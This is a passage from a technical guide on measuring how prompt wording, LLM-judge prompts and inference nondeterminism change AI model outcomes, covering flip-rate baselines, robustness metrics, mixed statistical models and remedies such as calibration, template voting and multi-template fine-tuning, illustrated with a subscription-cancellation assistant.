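| Models, reworded prompts | 0.24 |

In Subasic and colleagues' breakdown by task and model, the average for reworded prompts is higher, at 0.40, but still half the human figure. When the models rated the correctness of answers, the task closest to Hua's, κ was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B but only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. Rewording the judging prompt could also change how the judged systems ranked. It changed 43% of rank positions on one set of factual questions but none on one set of dialogues.

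*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found smaller effects with 25 judges. Every judge assessed each item twice under each of two wordings, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that arose even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the judges had to say whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" cut the drop in coherence agreement to 7.4 points, which means that much of the instability came from the number of options on the scale.

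Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Hua's team, who kept the judging prompt nearly constant and so could not measure how much its wording affected the judge. There are still good reasons to trust Hua's main result. The judge compared each reply with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict, which is easier than rating coherence. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (overall κ of 0.92), and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the scores. Readers shouldn't extend the result to judges that rate how helpful or polite a reply was.

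Repeating a judge's verdict doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The answer the judge preferred most often changed with the prompt in five of the 20 judge-question combinations. The sample is small, but chance alone should seldom reverse a clear majority of 20 verdicts.

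A tester who needs a model judge should ask it yes-or-no questions that it can check against a record, such as "Does this reply give 30 June as the end date?" The judging prompt should stay the same for all the wordings under test. Trying a second version of that prompt on a sample will show whether the conclusion depends on how the prompt is written. On yes-or-no tasks, Subasic and colleagues' original judging prompt matched the consensus of the five versions in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44% on tasks with a scale. Yes-or-no verdicts agree more often by chance, so the 94.7% figure somewhat overstates their consistency.

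### Why identical prompts can give different outputs

Rounding and batching can make a model answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at that setting and found that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the two causes combine. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

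A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor, divide these lists into parts, and how they divide them can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. Providers batch requests from many users to save time, so the assistant's reply to one customer can depend on how busy the provider is, although no text passes between the users. The same batch gives the same result every time. The lab found that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish, a common explanation for the variation, plays no part in the ordinary calculation of an answer.

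The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. A tiny rounding difference had evidently changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose, and the model then generated the rest of the response from different preceding text.

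Rounding matters most when no token is clearly the most probable. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The cancellation assistant's responses are more likely to vary for an ambiguous message such as "I can't afford this right now" than for a plain request to cancel. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of processors also affect responses. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding, because a difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

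Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But in a separate test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds with the faster version of the kernels, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on one's own machines, adopted the method. A company that hosts its own model can therefore remove this source of variation, while one that rents a model depends on what the provider offers.

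Removing random variation doesn't make a system less sensitive to wording, and it takes away a warning sign. If "cancel" and "pause" are almost tied, a deterministic system will still give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so the tester won't learn how close the two were.

### How many flips to expect by chance

To find out how many outcomes rewording changes, a tester first needs to know how many change without it. Suppose an item succeeds in 80% of runs. Two runs will differ if the first succeeds and the second fails, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, or if the reverse happens, which also has a probability of 16%. The item therefore disagrees with itself in 32% of pairs of runs. In general, if p is the probability of success, the expected flip rate between two identical runs is

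2p(1 − p).

If all the items in a test are like this one and the flip rate between two wordings is 35%, 32 of those 35 points would have occurred without any rewording. A tester who never repeated a prompt might attribute all 35 to the rewording. With 400 items, even the remaining 3 points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two such flip rates is about 3.3 points.

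If the probability of success is p under one wording and q under the other, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

For an item with a success rate of 80% under the first wording, this gives:

| Success rate under the second wording | Flip rate between the wordings |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
| 75% | 35% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 40% | 56% |

A flip rate of 35% therefore corresponds to a drop in success from 80% to 75%. That drop may well matter to the company, but it is much smaller than a change in a third of outcomes.

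The baseline flip rate has to be measured by repeating runs with the same wording, because it can't be calculated from the average score. An average of 80% could mean that every item succeeds four times out of five, and then an expected 32% of items would flip between two runs. It could also mean that 80% of the items always succeed and the rest always fail, and then none would flip. In the second case, a flip rate of 35% between wordings would be entirely due to the wording.

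*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at temperature zero. Models had to say whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated, after seeing four labelled examples. The table shows how many answers changed between two runs when the researchers replaced the examples and when they changed nothing.

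| Model | New examples | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.4% | 11.6% |

New examples change a prompt more than a paraphrase does, but the same subtraction applies. In the first column, GPT-5.5 looks much more sensitive to the examples than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but subtracting the second column makes it look less sensitive, at 2.3 points against 5.3. A baseline measured on one model also can't be used for another. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same test differed on 5.37% of items across all the models, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

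Subtraction has a weakness, however. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that rewording adds fewer flips than one might expect. For an item that either succeeds or fails, the flips beyond the average of the two wordings' own baselines come to

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If rewording lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, the two baseline flip rates are 32% and 48%, which average 40%. The flip rate between the wordings is 44%, only 4 points above that average, even though the assistant fails twice as often with the new wording. A small excess over a high baseline is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

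In *JudgeSense*, Llama 3 8B gave every item the same coherence rating when the prompt was repeated, but only 66.8% of items when it was reworded, a drop of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement fell only 5 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, yet its ratings under the two wordings matched less often than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the drop for any judge whose ratings match less than 90% of the time when the prompt is repeated. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a standard needs one like it because an erratic system could otherwise appear insensitive to wording.

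Average scores also move by chance. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 maths problems at a temperature of 0.7, and accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs, accuracy differed by at least 3 percentage points. A problem-by-problem statistical test correctly found no significant difference in any pair.

Showing that one particular kind of rewording changes answers requires a different baseline, which is how often an ordinary paraphrase changes them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. A plain paraphrase of one sentence changed 14.1%, so the model showed no special sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier dataset by Gourabathina and colleagues that varied gender and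 style. Once they allowed for the effect of ordinary paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. If angry messages change 15% of the cancellation assistant's outcomes, the company should find out how many a neutral paraphrase changes before attributing the changes to anger.

### Repeat, reword, then rescore by hand

These checks work best in a fixed order. Suppose the company wants to compare its usual template with a reworded one on 400 test conversations. The figures that follow are illustrative.

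Two initial runs of the usual template, with every test account restored in between, differ in 24 outcomes, or 6%. Had the figure been 20%, each conversation would have needed more runs before a comparison of wordings could reveal much. Starting with the repeats also takes little extra work, because the same runs serve as one side of the later comparison.

Next, it runs the reworded template twice, alternating with further runs of the usual one so that any change in the provider's load or model affects both. The two runs of the reworded template differ on 40 conversations, so the average baseline is 32, or 8%. Comparing one run of each template gives 60 different outcomes, or 15%. Rewording therefore seems to account for 7 percentage points.

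Finally, two employees read the replies and account records for all the conversations that flipped, without knowing which template produced which. They find that the scorer misread 16 of the 60 flips between templates, mostly because the reworded template led to confirmations with unexpected wording. Among the repeats, it misread four flips for each template. After correction, the flip rate between templates is 44 out of 400, or 11%, and the baseline is 28, or 7%. This lowers the estimated effect of rewording from 7 percentage points to 4. The employees should also read a random sample of conversations that didn't flip, because a scorer that accepts any polite reply will miss real failures.

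Those 4 points could come from 16 conversations that always succeed under one template and always fail under the other, or from 64 conversations whose chance of success differs by 50 points between templates, since 64 × 0.5² is also 16. To tell which, the company can run each flipped conversation another ten times under both templates. A conversation that succeeds ten times with the usual template and never with the reworded one almost certainly failed because of the wording. One that succeeds eight times with the usual template and seven with the reworded one probably flipped by chance.

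## Choosing the figures to report

A test of five wordings on 400 conversations gives 2,000 results with one run each. The tester has to condense them into a few figures, and the choice of figures can decide which of two systems looks better. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on the purpose of the test. A company picking a template for its assistant needs a different figure from a developer publishing results for a new model.

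### Two assistants under five wordings

Suppose the subscription company compares two assistants, A and B, under the same five wordings. These success rates, in percent, are illustrative.

| System | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 72 |
| B | 84 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 83 |

The next table lists seven ways to summarize the scores. In the formulas, sᵢ is the score under wording i, W is the number of wordings and s̄ is the mean score.

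| Measure | In words | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by the number of wordings | s̄ = Σᵢ sᵢ / W | 86 | 83 |
| Best score | Highest score | max sᵢ | 91 | 84 |
| Worst-case score | Lowest score | min sᵢ | 72 | 82 |
| Fifth percentile | Lowest score that at least 5% of wordings do not exceed | min{x : share of sᵢ ≤ x is at least 0.05} | 72 | 82 |
| Spread | Best score minus worst | max sᵢ − min sᵢ | 19 | 2 |
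| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean | √(Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² / W) | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Combined performance score | Best score, reduced by its lead over the mean (scores as fractions) | max sᵢ · (1 − (max sᵢ − s̄)) | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher worst-case score. If customers type these wordings, the mean is useful when it weights each wording by how often they use it. A averages 89.5% on the first four wordings, while B averages 83% on those four and scores 83% on the fifth. A therefore stays ahead on the weighted mean until about 37% of customers use wording 5.

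If the five wordings are versions of the company's own template, the best score matters more, because the company can use wording 1 every time. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score to developers building a particular application and the mean to those describing a new model. In their word puzzles, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 under the best instructions but had lower mean scores, because they did badly with many of the paraphrases.

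Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, also take a maximum, but for a different purpose. They trained English and Spanish models on the same material in translation, yet the models' scores still differed by more than 2 points under ordinary multiple-choice scoring. When they wrote each answer option in several ways and scored it by the phrasing to which the model gave the highest probability, the gap fell below 1 point. That method tests whether a model has learned a fact, however it is phrased. A customer types one message and gets one reply, so a best-of-several figure would overstate how well the service works.

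Mizrahi and colleagues offer the combined performance score for choosing a model to run many tasks, such as a chatbot whose users see and write the prompts. Its second factor, which they call saturation, is high when the best score is close to the mean. A's saturation is 0.95 and B's is 0.99, but A's higher best score outweighs the difference. A therefore gets the higher combined score, even though one wording in five brings its success rate down to 72%. This makes the combined score a poor guide for a company that can't accept a 72% success rate for any group of customers.

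For such a company, the worst-case score is the natural figure, provided the number of wordings is reported with it. The comparison must also use each system's own worst wording, which is wording 5 for A and wording 4 for B.

Unlike the worst-case score, a low percentile doesn't keep falling as the tester adds wordings, but it takes more wordings to estimate. With 20 or fewer, the fifth percentile is the worst score. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the fifth percentile for consumer services, the median for typical performance, and the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

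Spread and standard deviation help a developer decide whether wording needs attention, but neither measures how good a system is. An assistant that fails every request has a spread of zero. Both figures can also be the same whether one wording scores unusually low or unusually high. Scores of 81, 82, 83, 84 and 100 have the same mean, spread and standard deviation as A's, but a worst-case score of 81. Readers also need to know the divisor, because some software divides by W − 1 instead of W, which would raise A's standard deviation from 7.1 to 7.9.

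Small spreads may be due to chance. With 400 conversations per wording, each of B's scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its spread of 2 points is no evidence that wording affects B.

### The baseline behind a robustness ratio

The prompt robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use is accuracy on paraphrases over accuracy on the originals, with a cap of 1:

R = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1).

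Dividing by the original accuracy lets a buyer compare the sensitivity of a strong agent with that of a weak one, but the ratio depends on which wording someone chooses as the original. If it is wording 1, A's other four scores average 84.75% and its ratio is 84.75/91, or 0.93. If it is wording 5, the others average 89.5% and the ratio is 89.5/72, or 1.24, which the cap reduces to 1. The same five scores can therefore imply that A loses 7% of its accuracy when customers rephrase, or that it loses none. B's ratio is at least 0.985 whichever wording is chosen.

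A benchmark's published wording often produces untypical scores. Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average with the original instructions on seven of the ten word puzzles used by Mizrahi and colleagues. A ratio based on those instructions would make the model look fragile. On one puzzle, Flan-T5-XXL scored almost four standard deviations below its average with the original instructions, so its ratio would be a perfect 1.

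The cap prevents a bad original wording from giving a system extra credit, but it also hides how much better the alternatives do. If wording 5 is the one in service, the company would want to know that the alternatives score 17.5 points higher on average. Reporting both accuracies beside the ratio makes this difference visible.

Further averaging can hide the paraphrase ratio. The top agent on Princeton University's tracker has a robustness score of 0.94, the mean of 1.00 for tool failures, 0.98 for changes to its environment and 0.84 for paraphrases. The overall reliability score then averages robustness with two other dimensions, so the paraphrase ratio has a weight of one ninth. A buyer who cares how an agent handles differences in customers' wording should look up the paraphrase ratio.

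### When gains and losses cancel

None of these measures shows which conversations failed. Suppose the company tests B on 100 conversations, and 83 succeed under wording 2 and 83 under wording 3. The 17 failures could be the same conversations both times, or there could be 34 conversations that succeed under one wording and fail under the other. If G conversations change from failure to success and L from success to failure, out of n,

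change in accuracy = (G − L)/n, and flip rate = (G + L)/n.

With 17 gains and 17 losses, accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 34%. A's score falls by 19 points from wording 1 to wording 5, but its flip rate could be as low as 19%. B could therefore treat more customers differently than A does, even though B's spread is much smaller.

*Same Question, Different Answers* found this kind of cancellation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when the most common outcome across all wordings of each question counted instead. However, the two outcomes differed on 13.9% of questions. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 23.1% of outcomes changed while accuracy stayed the same.

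These percentages include gains and losses, but also questions where a model moved between a wrong answer and no answer. The researchers also relied on deterministic settings instead of measuring how often outcomes changed without rewording. Even so, the percentages are far larger than the changes in accuracy. The study also reports gains and losses separately, as a cancellation service should, because one customer's success doesn't help another whose request fails.

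A flip rate also needs a definition. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model that can read images, on questions about chest X-rays. The answer changed in 4.8% of comparisons between a question and one paraphrase. With three paraphrases per question, 12.4% of questions had at least one changed answer. If each paraphrase independently changed 4.8% of answers, using ten per question would raise the share of questions with a changed answer to about 39%, although the model would be no more sensitive to wording. The rate per comparison is therefore better for comparing tests that use different numbers of paraphrases.

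PromptSensiScore, from Zhuo and colleagues, extends pairwise comparison to every pair of wordings. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the system gets item j right under wording i, and 0 otherwise. The score for item j is the average difference over all pairs of wordings,

Sⱼ = Σ_{i<k} |yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ| / (W(W − 1)/2),

and PromptSensiScore is the average of Sⱼ over all items. With 12 wordings there are 66 pairs. If 11 wordings succeed and one fails, 11 pairs disagree and Sⱼ is 0.17. If six succeed and six fail, 36 pairs disagree and Sⱼ is 0.55.

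A PromptSensiScore of 0.1 therefore means that two wordings drawn at random give different outcomes on 10% of items. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard lower scores as high robustness, though they note that requirements vary by task. For graded answers, y can be any quality score from 0 to 1, and the result is the expected difference in quality. But PromptSensiScore does not subtract ordinary variation between runs, so a system with an 80% chance of success on each item, whatever the wording, would score about 0.32.

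Strict accuracy counts only the items that succeed under every wording:

strict accuracy = (1/n) Σⱼ (y₁ⱼ · y₂ⱼ · … · y_Wⱼ).

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) proposes the same measure for reordered answer options but calls it "worst accuracy", which readers can easily confuse with the score under the worst wording. B's worst-case score is 82%, but its strict accuracy on 100 conversations could be anywhere from 15% to 82%, depending on whether the wordings fail on the same conversations.

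### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A reported score also needs a margin of error, which depends on whether the score describes the fixed items in a benchmark or the larger population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

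If pⱼ is the system's chance of success on item j, benchmark accuracy is the average of pⱼ over the n items tested, and generalised accuracy is the average over the whole population of items. The same number is often the best estimate of both, but its uncertainty can be very different for each. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for two illustrative systems that both score 80% on 400 items.

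| System | Benchmark, 1 run | Generalised, 1 run | Benchmark, 5 runs | Generalised, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item succeeds 80% of the time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% of items always succeed, the rest never do | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The company learns nothing new about the second system by repeating the test, because the only uncertainty is whether other items would be harder or easier. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives 2.0 for both systems after one run. This value is correct for generalised accuracy but too large for the second system's benchmark accuracy.

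Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who wants to know how an assistant will handle future customers needs the interval for generalised accuracy.

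The report also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. For right-or-wrong results, a basic version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ + uⱼ, with uⱼ drawn from a bell curve.

This is PromptEval's formula rewritten for the logarithm of the odds of success, with the ability θₘ of model m in place of a template's quality, and uⱼ for how easy item j is. It is a "mixed" model because it gives each of the 22 language models a fixed value, since the evaluator wants to know about these particular models, but treats the items as a random sample from a larger population. If θ is 2, the language model succeeds on an average item 88% of the time, and on a harder item with u = −2 it succeeds 50% of the time.

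In NIST's tests, this method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to ordinary averaging, with narrower intervals. The gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which the evaluator has to check. The method also reveals patterns that an average hides. For example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both the penguin table and logical fallacy tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Results on the penguin task varied more between questions than those on the fallacy task, but varied less when the models repeated the same question.

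### Adding the wording to the model

NIST divides variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A standard for systems that are sensitive to wording needs at least one more part. With the same wordings applied to every item, the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ + uⱼ + vᵢ + tᵢⱼ.

Here vᵢ is the general effect of wording i, and tᵢⱼ is the extra effect of that wording on item j. If t is zero, a wording with v = −0.5 would lower success from 88% to 82% on the average item above and from 50% to 38% on the hard one.

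When every customer message has its own paraphrases, no wording is shared across messages, so a wording's overall effect can't be estimated. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) handles this by nesting wordings within tasks, so that each paraphrase has an effect only within its own task. The statistical model also pulls estimates based on few runs towards the overall average, which keeps one noisy result from looking like a large effect.

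Whether to treat the effect of wording as random depends on the claim. If the claim covers customers' own phrasings, the phrasings tested are a sample from a larger population, so their effect belongs in the margin of error. If the company fixes its template and promises results only for that template, the wording is part of the stated conditions and adds no uncertainty.

Messing uses a linear version of this approach that works directly on scores. Without the terms for judges and temperature, the variance of the average is

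σ²_item/n + σ²_wording/W + σ²_interaction/(nW) + σ²_run/(nWR),

where R is the number of runs per item and wording. Take illustrative standard deviations of 30 points for items, 5 for wordings, 15 for the interaction and 20 for runs. With 400 items, ten wordings and one run each, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.3 points. An analyst who left out the two wording terms would report ±3.0.

Intervals that leave out sources of variation can create apparent differences between models. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals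 are a reason not to choose between two models on a small lead, though they don't prove that the models are equally good.

A mixed model can still describe some systems badly. System A has four scores within 3 points of each other and one far below, which does not resemble a bell curve. The model's estimate would show moderate variation across A's wordings, but not that a single wording causes nearly all of it, so a report should also give the individual scores.

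### A formula that sent every mixed result to zero

The Princeton team's tracker shows how a plausible formula can go wrong. Its outcome consistency score was meant to fall smoothly from 1, when repeated runs of a task always have the same outcome, to 0, when half succeed and half fail. The original formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1.

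For pass-or-fail results with an observed success rate p, that largest variance is p(1 − p). The team computed the variance of the runs with the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with a mixed result. The formula gave −0.25, and a rule against negative scores turned it into 0. The corrected formula is

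consistency = (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Removing only the small-sample correction would still have given a score of 0, because p(1 − p) divided by p(1 − p) is 1. The new formula also divides the variance, p(1 − p), by 0.25, its largest possible value, so the score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which equals (2p − 1)².

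Averaged over tasks, the old score was in effect the share of tasks on which every run gave the same result. That share is reasonable to report if it is labeled as such, but it tends to fall as the number of runs grows. The corrected score is easier to understand through the flip rate between identical runs, 2p(1 − p). The score equals 1 minus twice that rate, so four successes in five give a flip rate of 32% and a corrected score of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

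The number of runs still matters. An agent that succeeds at random on half its attempts should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail.

Four readers independently reported the mistake in the preprint, and the team corrected it in the final paper. A standard that defines its own score should print the formula with a worked example. The example should include a mixed result, because the mistaken and corrected formulas both give 1 for five successes in five runs but differ for four in five.

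### The minimum to report

No single index can replace the figures below. They should come with a file of individual results so that readers with other purposes can compute other measures. The example entries are for a cancellation assistant tested on 400 requests, each written in five styles. Whether 86% is good enough for angry customers should be decided in the operating envelope.

| Figure | What to state with it | Illustrative entry |
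|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Number of items, wordings and runs, and how the tester chose the items and wordings | 400 requests sampled from chat records, five styles, two runs each |
| Mean success rate | The weights, the 95% interval and what the interval covers | 92% with equal weights; 90% to 94% for similar requests in these five styles |
| Score for each wording or style | With more than 20, the worst score and the fifth percentile | Plain 95%, polite 94%, curt 93%, hesitant 92%, angry 86% |
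| Flip rate between wordings | Whether it counts pairs of wordings or items with any change | 11% of pairs |
| Flip rate between identical runs | The same definition as for wordings | 7% of pairs |
| Strict accuracy | The number of wordings and runs that had to succeed | 75% succeeded in all five styles, one run each |
| Any ratio or index | The formula, its version and the figures that went into it | Robustness ratio 0.96: 91.25% in the other styles, divided by 95% in the plain style |
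| Scoring method | What counted as success, and who checked the scorer | Correct billing record and confirmation; two employees checked every flip and a sample of other results |

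## Making a system less sensitive before setting its limits

Suppose the company decides that a success rate of 86% with angry customers is too low. Before restricting what the assistant does for them, it can try to make the assistant less sensitive to wording. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much access to the model they need and whether the company pays once or with every request.

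| Remedy | Access needed | Cost once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for favoured answers | Answer probabilities | Almost none |
| Averaging over templates | Answer probabilities | One request per template |
| Voting over templates | Replies only | One request per template |
| Shuffling the options | Replies, or probabilities for averaging | One request per order |
| Training on varied formats | The model's weights | None |
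| Training for equal outputs | The weights and the training objective | None |
| Converting requests to a fixed form | Replies only | Usually one extra request |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company that runs an open model itself can change them. Some providers of closed models sell further training, known as fine-tuning, but give customers little control over the method.

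*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five remedies on 52 tasks, using eight open models with one to nine billion parameters. Every task had a fixed list of answers. The study varied punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering, and measured the spread in results over ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

### Correcting for favoured answers

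A model may lean towards "pause" whatever the customer writes. Batch Calibration estimates this lean from a batch of B messages and subtracts it. For message x and action y, the corrected score is

log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ),

and the system picks the action with the highest score. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities. Suppose a message gives "pause" 50% and "cancel" 40%, while their typical probabilities (geometric means) over the batch are 50% and 25%. The ratios are 1.0 for "pause" and 1.6 for "cancel", so the corrected system cancels.

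This was the most effective of the five remedies against format changes. Seleznyov and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. It needs no labelled data, but it works only where the system chooses from a fixed list.

Batch Calibration also assumes that each answer is right about equally often. When the researchers reduced each task so that one answer was right 90% of the time, every method did worse, and Batch Calibration declined most. Its average rank among the five methods compared worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. A cancellation service could easily have this problem. If nine in ten messages really are requests to cancel, the high average for "cancel" reflects what customers want, and the correction would wrongly discount it. The company could estimate the lean from a balanced sample instead,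 but someone would have to label the messages.

A simpler change is to rank the probabilities of the permitted actions instead of letting the model write its choice. When Gemma 2 9B's answers were ranked rather than generated, its average rose from 55% to 66%, and the standard deviation between formats fell from about 16 points to 1.5. Some of that difference may come from scoring, because the generated text had to match the answer exactly. Hua and colleagues found that scores varied widely with ranking when templates asked for a full sentence, so the prompt should ask for only the action.

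### Averaging, voting and shuffling

Another approach is to put each message into several templates and combine the results. Averaging the probabilities over five templates significantly lowered the spread on four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy, sometimes because of a single bad template. For example, if four templates give "cancel" 55% and "pause" 45%, and a fifth gives "cancel" 1% and "pause" 99%, the averages are 44% and 56%, so the assistant pauses the subscription. A majority vote would choose "cancel" by four to one.

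Voting also works with closed models that don't provide probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on ten of the tasks with two large models from that period. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points on GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 on DeepSeek V3, while accuracy rose by 0.1 points on each. Paying for five requests to reduce the spread by a point or two is poor value on most tasks, but it might be worthwhile on those where the spread reached 8 to 10 points. An agent should vote on the proposed action before the billing software executes anything, because otherwise it could issue five refunds.

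The company can also counter letter and position bias by shuffling the options and combining the answers by content. How it combines them can change the result. In the radiator example, Phi-3-mini always chose A, so a vote would have ended in a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities would probably have chosen "heat", which kept a large share of the probability even in the versions the model got wrong. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, describes a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It estimates the bias towards each letter from a few shuffled items and removes it from the rest. The cancellation assistant has only three actions, so three orders would put each action in each place once.

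None of these methods changes the model, so the sensitivity returns when the company stops using them. Combining templates also doesn't help much if the customer's words cause the failure, because every template contains the same message.

### Training on varied formats

Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on many prompt formats to make them less sensitive to format. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly on only one of the eight models and rose on another. Accuracy itself rose well above that of the other methods, which is unsurprising because only this one learned from labelled answers to the same tasks.

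New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference to the results. But accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt when the training examples came from a different dataset. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on public data instead of its own customers' requests could therefore make the assistant less accurate.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, obtained better results with small models. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of unseen tasks. They scored answers by overlap with a reference answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on several templates per dataset instead of one raised the worst-template score from 21.0 to 36.3 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 30.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst-template score.

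The experiment trained all the weights of the two small models but used LoRA on the two larger ones. The larger models' weaker results could therefore be due to their size or to LoRA, though LoRA also did little to reduce the spread in Seleznyov's study. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is an alternative to training, and on Qwen3 8B it worked better than training on a single template. But the company pays to process the examples with every request and pays for training only once, so a busy service has more reason to train than one with a few hundred conversations a month.

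### Resolving conflicts between templates

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* examines why training on several templates helps so little. Training uses the gradient to change each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients across templates made the update about a fifth smaller.

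The thesis proposes two ways of combining the gradients. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of each template's gradients. For each weight, it then adds the remaining gradients across templates and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If three templates give +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, ordinary averaging moves the weight by 0.07 (before scaling). The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and moves the weight by 0.35. Prompt-DARE works the same way but discards gradients at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

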